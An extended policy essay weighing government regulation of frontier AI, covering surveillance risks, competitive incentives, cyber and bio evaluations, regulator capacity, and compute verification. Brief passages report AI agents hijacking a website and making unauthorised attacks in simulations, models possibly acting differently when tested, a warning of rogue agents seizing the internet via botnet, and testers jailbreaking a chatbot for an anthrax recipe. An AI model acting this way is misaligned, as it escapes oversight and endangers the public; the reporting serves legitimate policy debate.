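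Oversight of private developers does not by itself give the state sole possession of the strongest AI. A ban on private development with an exemption for the military would come much closer. For the state to then hold unchecked power, its lead would have to last, the technology would have to replace the people who might otherwise refuse the government's orders, and elections, courts and foreign rivals would all have to fail to stop it. This may be unlikely, but the harm would be extraordinarily hard to reverse.

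### Rules for a few companies and rules for everyone

Supporters of a regulator can answer that regulating a few large developers is different in kind from monitoring a population. An inspector who reads a drug company's trial results doesn't learn which medicines people keep at home. Similarly, an official could check how a developer tests its models and protects their parameters without reading anyone's chatbot conversations. The regulator would observe a small number of engineers and executives at work, in companies that knew the rules when they chose to build frontier models.

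How invasive inspection must be depends on the technology. In another chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba explain that inspectors can monitor more than a thousand nuclear facilities because making bomb material takes large, expensive plants that are difficult to hide. Hacking tools don't require such plants, and an international inspectorate for them would have to be so invasive that Nouri and Chyba treat the idea as absurd. Training frontier AI models currently resembles the nuclear case because a handful of developers do it in very large data centres. Copies of an open-weight model on private computers are much more like hacking tools.

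Regulation can also restrict state surveillance. In *Debate*, a 2023 exchange in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Ronald Bailey argued for regulating AI because he feared what governments would do with it. He wanted to ban real-time facial recognition by government agents. China had installed more than 500 million cameras, and its police had used the data to find and question people who protested against COVID-19 lockdowns. China did not need a frontier-safety regulator to build that system, and the absence of one in the United States does not prevent a similar system there.

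But a regulator confined to a few companies could still reach many people indirectly, since chatbot providers can hold records of what their users type. If the law required providers to report suspicious users, officials could learn about the public without installing their own surveillance equipment. Politicians could also pressure or intimidate a few developers more easily than thousands. The distinction between regulating companies and regulating citizens is therefore a good answer to the charge of mass surveillance, but a much weaker one to fears about licences and censorship.

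### How a power grows

Critics reply that a regulator will come to cover more people and machines than it did under the first law. If training costs keep falling, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the regulator must either leave once-frontier capabilities outside its control or lower its threshold. Successive reductions would bring in more companies, then universities, and eventually people with a few powerful machines.

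A power created for one purpose can also be used for others. Bostrom quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez about cameras that a government installs in homes but activates only with a warrant. Officials might respect that limit for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would remain available to a government that panicked or turned malicious. Caplan similarly argues that a world environmental agency strong enough to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because environmental policy affects the whole economy. The same argument could apply to an AI regulator, since AI is at least as broad a subject.

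Neither kind of growth is inevitable. A government can give up a power, though a later one may take it back. Romania lifted its typewriter controls in the early 1960s, and Ceaușescu's law imposed new ones two decades later. Much depends on who can extend the rules. If only the legislature can lower a threshold or add a new purpose, critics can fight the change before a public vote, whereas they may learn of it only afterwards if the agency can act alone.

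A fair comparison should also consider what governments without a regulator might do after a disaster. Bostrom expects that the destruction of a few cities would create broad support for universal surveillance, and even for imprisoning a hundred innocent people to stop one attacker. He suggests that a careful system, begun in calm conditions, might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by making a harsher system less likely in a crisis. This is a reason to build modest institutions early if they prevent disasters or restrain the reaction to them. If they do neither, they would only help a frightened government build the harsher system sooner.

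## The case that unregulated frontier development is the larger risk

Many supporters of binding rules also fear an overbearing state. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei warns that AI could help a government seize power by surprise, and he calls for new limits on government surveillance. But he adds that companies have sometimes captured a state or come to act like one, as the East India Company did. He doubts that it is safe to entrust AI entirely to governments or entirely to companies. If he is right, refusing to create a regulator leaves companies with dangerous power.

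Supporters also argue that incentives will lead even well-informed, well-meaning developers to take more risk than the public would accept.

### Who pays for a catastrophe

A developer that releases a model early keeps the extra revenue, but strangers bear most of the harm if somebody uses the model to shut down hospitals. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Courts can shift some of it back to the developer by awarding damages, but they can't collect more than the company is worth.

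Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can release a model now, with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, or spend $20 billion on a delay that removes the risk. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the delay would save society more than it costs. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, and it does better by releasing the model now. These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If the chance of disaster were 0.1%, the expected damage would be $10 billion, and the delay would cost society more than it saved.

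The threat of lawsuits therefore deters moderate harms better than enormous ones. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law but denies that it alone can ensure safety. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who would go further than Amodei on safety, quotes him on this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees that "the incentives do not line up".

Executives have a personal reason to avoid a disaster that would kill everyone, including them. But an executive who expects a rival to build the same system anyway may conclude that holding back would save nobody.

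### Competition between developers

A developer that delays a model for safety may lose customers and investors to a competitor that doesn't. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post from 30 November 2026, acknowledges that a company can lose its competitive position by being cautious and that labs cannot see what standards their rivals apply. Each lab therefore has to guess whether its rivals will match its restraint or exploit it.

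*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, describes a mathematical model by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. In the model, two players decide whether to race to develop AI or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of the technology, and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on the conditions, both pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the other player races to catch up. In another case, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat.

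The column applies the model to the United States and China, but two companies could face the same choices. A regulator would help most when both companies want to pause, because inspections and penalties would give each a reason to expect the other to comply. If both would rather race, the penalties would have to outweigh the value of winning, which could be enormous.

An American regulator could not give an American lab the same assurance about a Chinese one. Amodei answers, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, such as by restricting chip exports. The New Indian Express points out that in the mathematical model, the trailing player stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect.

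Competition can also encourage safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practices. He still calls the commercial pressure against safety "very real", and he admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field even if it sets a good example.

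### What outsiders cannot see

Customers can reward careful developers only if they can tell them apart from careless ones, and the developers hold most of the evidence. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI officials had kept quiet for weeks after learning that the company's agents had hijacked a German website (carried by The Business Times as *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

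Supporters want a regulator that could demand such information, but a duty to publish may not be enough. Mowshowitz values the risk reports that some labs already release, but he can't see how to write a requirement that an uncooperative company couldn't easily game.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Most regulation can work by trial and error. A carmaker recalls a faulty brake, a court compensates the injured, and officials tighten the standard. That process breaks down if the first serious failure releases a deadly, contagious pathogen, or if thieves copy a dangerous model's parameters and pass them on, because neither compensation nor a recall could undo the harm.

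Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to control. This strengthens Wiblin's point that a government waiting for certainty may act too late. Amodei worries more about biological attacks than hacking, because he thinks the attackers would have a strong advantage over defenders and the death toll could be much higher.

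Delay can cause permanent losses too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay could lead to many preventable deaths. Ball also warns that early rules are hard to reverse. The risk of irreversible harm therefore supports a brief delay aimed at a specific danger better than it supports stopping AI development indefinitely.

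### What the hacking tests found

These arguments matter little unless frontier models can do a lot of damage. The best evidence that they can comes from cybersecurity, where testers can let a model attack a simulated network and measure how far it gets.

The UK AI Security Institute built "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulation of an attack on a company's network, from exploring it to taking it over. The institute estimates that the whole attack would take human experts 20 hours. It reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April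 2025.

A later version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It also completed the institute's second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to finish.

The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once somebody had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, but many real organisations have weak defences. It also expected performance to keep rising if the model could use more computing than the test allowed.

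OpenAI made a stronger claim about its own model five months later. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. ThaiCERT (2026), a Thai cybersecurity body, relayed a test result of 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns software flaws into working attacks.

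OpenAI released Astra two days after the announcement, with stronger protections against harmful hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), it kept those tools for a limited group. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. People who trust self-regulation can point out that OpenAI found a danger and restricted its own product. Supporters of regulation reply that OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged its own safeguards, and stood to profit from the release. OpenAI's claim about the capability agrees with the British results, but it is weaker evidence because OpenAI, unlike the institute, has a model to sell.

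### Biology and the range of expert opinion

The evidence on biological weapons is much less alarming. Frontier models beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but making a pathogen also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work relevant to making viruses. The trial, the largest public one of its kind, had 153 participants and found no statistically significant improvement from using the models.

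The researchers registered their plan in advance and had independent judges assess the results, so the trial deserves more weight than a score on a written test. But a trial of 153 people can easily miss a modest benefit, so the result does not show that the models were useless. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which came well before Mythos Preview and Astra, and it provides little evidence about how much AI could help a trained biologist.

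A hacking model can carry out an attack itself, with no physical work, so the gap between a test and the real world depends mostly on the target's defences. The trial therefore gives little reassurance about cyberattacks. The hacking results also don't establish that AI can help a beginner make a weapon in a laboratory.

Experts disagree even more about what comes next. In September, Amodei wrote that AI systems were starting to improve their successors across the industry. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The same month, OpenAI said that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to The Business Times. The two statements are compatible, since AI can start improving its successors long before it can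 do so without people, but they suggest different degrees of urgency. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported scepticism about a similar warning from Anthropic in June.

Amodei believes good choices can make the risks "very small", while Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". In the example of the trillion-dollar company, lowering the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1% reversed the answer, and informed people disagree by more than that. Their disagreement makes an expensive, permanent restriction hard to justify, but it is less of an obstacle to cheap measures, such as incident reports and outside tests, that would help settle who is right.

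### Who is asking for rules

Amodei did not always want the government to have power over releases. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had the same trouble with its own voluntary safety policy, where he says requirements that were fixed in advance but mattered little could easily take up 95% of the compliance work. The company therefore supported disclosure laws, including California's SB 53.

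By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees American aircraft safety. Qualified outsiders would test any model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He would limit this power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

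The next month, employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy that a GitHub user saved on 28 July, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It did not ask for a regulator. Dean Ball signed it despite his doubts about early regulation. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he said that he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

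OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and the company asked for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the request also included evaluations a model would have to pass before deployment. OpenAI also endorsed some California bills it had previously declined to support, citing the recent jump in capabilities.

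Days later, Amodei called for slower development, citing AI's growing role in building AI and the Hugging Face breach. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating among democracies, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. His November essay turned this into an outline for legislation. It included a possible 60- to 90-day wait before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Representative Greg Casar, who supports Sanders's proposed ban, said a slowdown would not be enough.

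### Whether the leaders are protecting themselves

President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express connects his question to the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century ago that an industry usually acquires its own regulation.

There are good reasons to suspect Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race while it called for a slower one. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. A limit on everyone's pace could preserve Anthropic's lead. Amodei promises in his own essay that a coordinated slowdown would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Warnings that a model is frighteningly powerful may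 also impress investors.

But a company's motive for making a claim doesn't determine whether the claim is true. The British hacking results would be just as worrying if Anthropic had opposed all regulation. Karpf himself accepts that commercial competition could lead to the worst outcomes. He objects to letting the industry police itself, which is a reason to have someone outside the industry do it.

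The terms of the latest requests are some evidence against capture. OpenAI wants the duties to fall on a small group of well-funded labs and to spare start-ups and researchers, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), which would limit the burden on most newcomers. Amodei opposes broad preemption of state laws and says that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would normally ask for both preemption and protection from lawsuits. OpenAI has been less definite, promising to support state legislation until Congress acts.

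The employees' letter is somewhat more independent evidence, because staff may risk their careers by criticising the pace of development. But some may own shares in their employers, and would then benefit from anything that protected those companies' positions.

Amodei's plan for coordination among democracies deserves the most suspicion. It would rely on an antitrust exemption that lets leading labs agree to limit the rate of progress. Labs with that permission might also coordinate against newcomers. A mandatory outside test is harder to explain as self-protection, since a bad result could stop a leading company from releasing its own model.

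## Whether governments can judge frontier AI competently

In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson called Congress "obviously less qualified" than AI developers to understand frontier AI and argued that federal rules therefore made little sense, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. He was right that developers know more, but Congress doesn't have to match them if it can write a workable law and find an agency able to make the technical judgements. Congress has a weak record of writing such laws. Agencies have made technical judgements better than critics such as Schmidt would predict, though only for some of the kinds a regulator would face.

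### Congress and its advisers

Jang points out in *We can't regulate AI* that in 1887 Congress required railway fares to be "reasonable and just" without understanding steam engines. The same law created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce the standard, but ten years later the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given the commission power to set rates. Congress did not add that power until 1906. Its members could regulate fares without knowing engineering, but they needed to know what powers an agency must have.

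Few members of Congress could assess a technical proposal about AI for themselves. Jay Obernolte, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, studied AI at graduate school and then founded a video game company. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) calls him "that rarest of birds, a legislator who understands science".

Congress used to have more help judging technology. The Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972, employed about 140 people, cost roughly $20 million a year and produced some 750 reports. In 1988 the office warned of a serious chance that the software for the Reagan administration's planned missile defence would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. Congress needs similar advice about AI because the people who understand the technology best are also promoting it.

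In 1995 a new Republican majority, which had promised to cut Congress's own costs, stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress never repealed the law that created the office and could reopen it with an appropriation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has done similar work on a smaller scale since 2019. Either office could tell members which of the methods in a bill already exist, though it could not test every new frontier model.

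The main obstacle in Congress, however, is disagreement, which more expertise would not remove. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft AI law of nearly 270 pages in June 2026. A group of House Democrats rejected it as a basis for discussion the same day, in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026). MeriTalk reported that trade unions objected because the draft would stop states from passing their own laws. Technical expertise could not settle whether states or the federal government should have that power.

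Earlier congressional working groups on AI produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. But a bipartisan task force co-led by Obernolte recommended putting the US testing centre into law, and the House Science Committee approved a bill to do so in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

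Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US Commerce Secretary, wants Congress to draw on outside expertise. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), she calls Congress "unprepared" and proposes a commission of legislators, former officials, developers and independent experts that would report within six months. She argues that Congress should require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies without waiting for the commission, which would work out who should enforce what.

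### Laws that came before their standards

Legislatures have also set deadlines that the technical work could not meet. The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and companies are expected to comply mainly by following detailed technical standards. The European standards bodies did not finish those standards on time. The EU then postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery.

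Besides unfinished standards, fears about European competitiveness also slowed the EU's AI Act, according to New York Times reporting that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Politics mattered even more in Colorado, which passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators could not agree on how to amend it, and in August 2025 they postponed it to the end of June 2026.

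The EU kept closer to its timetable for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted a code of practice in less than a year, with comments from industry and civil society, and the duties began in August 2025 as planned. The task was narrower, because the code's safety chapter concerned a handful of developers, while the high-risk standards had to cover uses ranging from exams to border control. This is some evidence that a frontier regulator would have less trouble with standards than a regulator of all AI.

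A late standard does more harm if other protections are already gone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that Congress could displace state AI laws at once, while the federal tests meant to replace them take years to develop, leaving companies under neither set of rules. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal tests are ready.

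### Who works for the testing bodies

Britain has hired the specialists that critics thought a government could not get. The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Its chief technology officer led a team at OpenAI, and its interim director was head of AI at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million.

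To recruit for the AI Security Institute, the government had to depart from the usual civil service pay scale for digital jobs. The institute's recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, with a "technical allowance" making up almost half of the top salary. AI companies still pay far more. Many of the institute's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report in The Star. Some described the work as a "tour of duty", so the institute will probably have to keep replacing staff.

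The US testing centre is in much worse condition, although most of the leading developers are American. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, though Trahan's office put the figure at $15 million. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the centre's parent agency has been filling in since, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

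The administration has also renamed the centre, which is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By August the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports, and members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* also described a plan to transfer three senior officials. Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more money and attention, but critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress its findings.

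A president can make such changes easily because Congress has never authorised the centre in law. The June draft would have done so and allowed it $100 million a year for three years. That would have given it a slightly larger budget than the British institute's, but money alone would not have protected its independence.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three but too few people to use them. It has around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report from October. Many of them do other work, such as enforcing copyright rules. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before it gained its enforcement powers, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The New York Times later counted about 40 in the safety unit. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's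 lead negotiator on the AI Act, considers the office's staffing nowhere near adequate.

### What the testers have found

The British testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined. A New York Times reporter watched four of them try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. It refused at first, but after they used a program to send it thousands of prompts, it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The team also took about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and get hacking advice from it. The institute tells developers about the flaws it finds, and the developers try to fix them.

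American officials have found flaws too. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US centre had discovered two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

These are useful results, and the testers got some of them quickly. The British institute published its hacking tests of Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, which counts against Thierer and Chilson's warning about obsolete audits. In September the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Developers have little reason to publicise such a comparison, so the public most needs outside testers for findings like this.

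But the methods have serious limits. The institute itself warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate how well a model can hack, because many models do better with more computing, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A regulator with a small budget could therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with a model. The institute is also studying whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour. If they do, good behaviour in a test would be poor evidence of how they will behave after release.

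The testers can create risks of their own. The AI Security Institute has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its cyber tests, and on 1 October it described new security measures for its evaluations and the work still to be done. It deserves some credit for publishing this. Much of its other research stays private, which may be sensible for research on bioweapons but makes it hard for outsiders to check how good the testing is.

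### Whose consent they need

Developers can refuse to answer the British institute's questions. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how leading models are trained, but the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both may be true if companies discuss their methods in general terms and withhold the details. Either way, the companies decide what to share. The American arrangement is also voluntary.

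Public bodies may also depend on AI companies for resources. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their AI models, twice what the government is spending on the lab. The lab will detect biological threats, not judge those companies, but a regulator that accepted similar gifts would have reason to avoid offending the donors. Individuals' conflicts of interest are easier to deal with. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the AI Security Institute, sold his stake in Anthropic when he joined, before the company's value rose more than a hundredfold.

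Since 2 August 2026, the EU has been able to compel developers to cooperate, while the other two must rely on requests. It can evaluate a model, restrict its availability, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor their models after release. It sent a larger group of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

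By early October the Commission had said that the requests made companies hand over information, but it would not give details. Such requests come before any investigation or fine, and the Commission has not yet shown that it can evaluate the answers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, and is discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI.

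Legal powers may also be less useful than they appear. The EU waited months to test Mythos because of American export-control orders, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. The official also admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies, because Europe depends on their technology. An EU regulator, unlike an American one, may therefore need some cooperation from the US government even when a developer has no right to refuse.

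### Aviation, nuclear power and medicines

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for a federal AI agency similar to those for nuclear energy and aircraft. Under the bill he announced in late September, the agency could write and enforce safety rules, and independent auditors in every frontier lab would report directly to it. The bill would also ban AI that improves itself without human input, at least until the government had set up safeguards.

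Both of his models have failed in ways that matter for AI. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work, since it could never employ enough engineers to check every part itself. When it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, it left much of the assessment of a new flight-control system to Boeing. A faulty reading from a single sensor could make the system push the plane's nose down. Boeing made the system more powerful during development, and some of the responsible FAA officials did not know.

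A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

The FAA had plenty of expertise, and large American airlines had become extremely safe under its supervision. Its mistakes were to rely on people whose employer would lose money if they found a problem, and then to wait after it had evidence of danger. AI regulators could repeat the first mistake by accepting developers' own test results, and they will be tempted to while they are short of staff. Khanna's auditors would report to the agency, which is sensible, but someone would still have to make sure developers told the auditors about late changes to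 a model.

Critics of nuclear regulation make the opposite complaint, that the regulator prevents too much from being built. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975, and the first reactor to go from initial application to producing power under it was a new unit at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2023. An AI agency with the same effect would amount to a ban.

The commission does not deserve all the blame for this. Utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and costs were rising. Vogtle's owners applied for a licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. Building the reactor took another eleven years, partly because of faulty work and the bankruptcy of its supplier. But licensing was expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million on its application, and the commission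 took about six years to certify the design.

For most of its history, the commission's job was to prevent reactor accidents. Nobody credited it when a reactor opened safely or blamed it for deaths from coal smoke that an unbuilt reactor would have prevented. In 2024 Congress told it to license reactors efficiently as well. An AI agency would need a similar instruction from the start, because AI companies replace their models within months and few companies could survive a six-year review.

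The Food and Drug Administration has sometimes been too lenient and sometimes too strict, but its best-known success came in 1960 and 1961, when Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide. The drug was already on sale in Europe and caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. American law then let a company sell a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected, so Kelsey kept sending the application back for more evidence. An official facing a deadline under the American AI Security Act might need the same persistence.

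The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller Vioxx, which its manufacturer withdrew in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, a scientist at the agency, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In February 2020 the FDA was too strict, requiring laboratories to get emergency authorisation for their own COVID-19 tests while the government's official test was faulty. The country lost most of a month in which it could have tracked the virus. Officials have a personal incentive to delay, because people harmed by a bad drug can sue and testify to Congress, while those harmed by a delay often never find out.

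The FDA could at least learn from Vioxx, because researchers could count heart attacks among people who took the drug and people who did not. Aviation officials can count crashes. An AI regulator has no comparable measure of the rare catastrophes it exists to prevent, so it could be far too strict or far too lenient for years without finding out.

### Which judgements officials can make

Governments have shown that they can identify specific dangers in AI systems. If testers get a recipe for anthrax out of a chatbot, its safeguards have failed, and recognizing this doesn't require a theory of AI. Failing to get one would prove much less, because the testers may have spent too little on the attempt or missed a trick that someone else will find later.

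Officials can more competently enforce a rule that blocks a release after testers demonstrate a listed danger than one that requires proof of safety. No government or developer has a method for proving that a frontier model is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology found no agreed way to evaluate loss of control or self-improvement. Even for hacking and biological weapons, where governments have useful tests, nobody has agreed on what result should stop a release. A licensing agency that demanded proof of safety today would either refuse every model or approve models on weak evidence.

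Officials have also not yet shown that they can judge a model whose developer resists. The British results come from companies that chose to cooperate, and those companies could stop cooperating if a bad result threatened a major product.

The EU could change this assessment soon. If its AI Office evaluated a model over the developer's objections, found a serious flaw, ordered a correction and defended the order in court, the case for giving officials power over releases would be much stronger. British and EU testers could separately examine the same model, record their predictions before its release, and compare them with what outside researchers discover over the next six months. If the predictions closely matched the findings, that would be good evidence of skill. But if a model helped someone make a pathogen by a method the testers had tried without success, even their narrower judgements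 would deserve much less trust.

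## How much enforcement would have to watch

Officials looking for a hidden training run have to watch the places where one could happen. Training a frontier model currently takes so much computing power that they could limit their monitoring to chip factories, data centres and the largest cloud customers. How long that lasts depends on how quickly training gets cheaper and on which models the regulator wants to catch.

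Rules about what people do with chatbots raise a separate problem, since they could affect every user.

### From the chip factory to the cloud customer

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI depends on it. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a handful of companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and that only a few factories, such as TSMC's in Taiwan and SMIC's in China, can make them.

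Under a chip register, those manufacturers would report each buyer, and the buyer would report where it installed the chips and whether it resold any. Officials would get a list of companies with a lot of computing power, not of people who own ordinary laptops. Manufacturers already keep sales records, so a government could start registering new chips quickly. Older chips that have changed hands several times are harder to trace.

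Location checks test whether the register is still accurate. The simplest method is to send inspectors to count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says governments could do this immediately if they had access to the buildings. The remote method relies on a secret key inside each chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. This can show that a chip is in Texas rather than Shanghai, but not which Texan warehouse it is in. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional location software. Older chips may lack such a feature, and an unplugged chip can't reply, so inspectors would still have to account for any that don't respond.

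Know-your-customer rules for cloud companies would cover developers who rent chips, whom a register of owners would miss. Providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so that they can bill them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that data centres also file usage reports. Neither duty requires providers to read customers' data. Identity checks are routine in other industries, so the rules could take effect soon. A determined customer could still evade them by using shell companies or splitting a job between providers. The number of people affected depends on the cut-off. A rule for customers who rent thousands of chips at once would cover few people, while a rule for every account would put even a student who rents one chip for an afternoon into official records.

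An inspector could check what the chips are computing by comparing a developer's declared training run with the traffic inside the data centre. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how this might work. Devices on the network cables capture the data passing between chips, and a small, simple computer stores a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors then repeat samples of the declared work on separate machines with no outside connection. If the results match, the inspectors have good evidence that the data centre ran the declared work.

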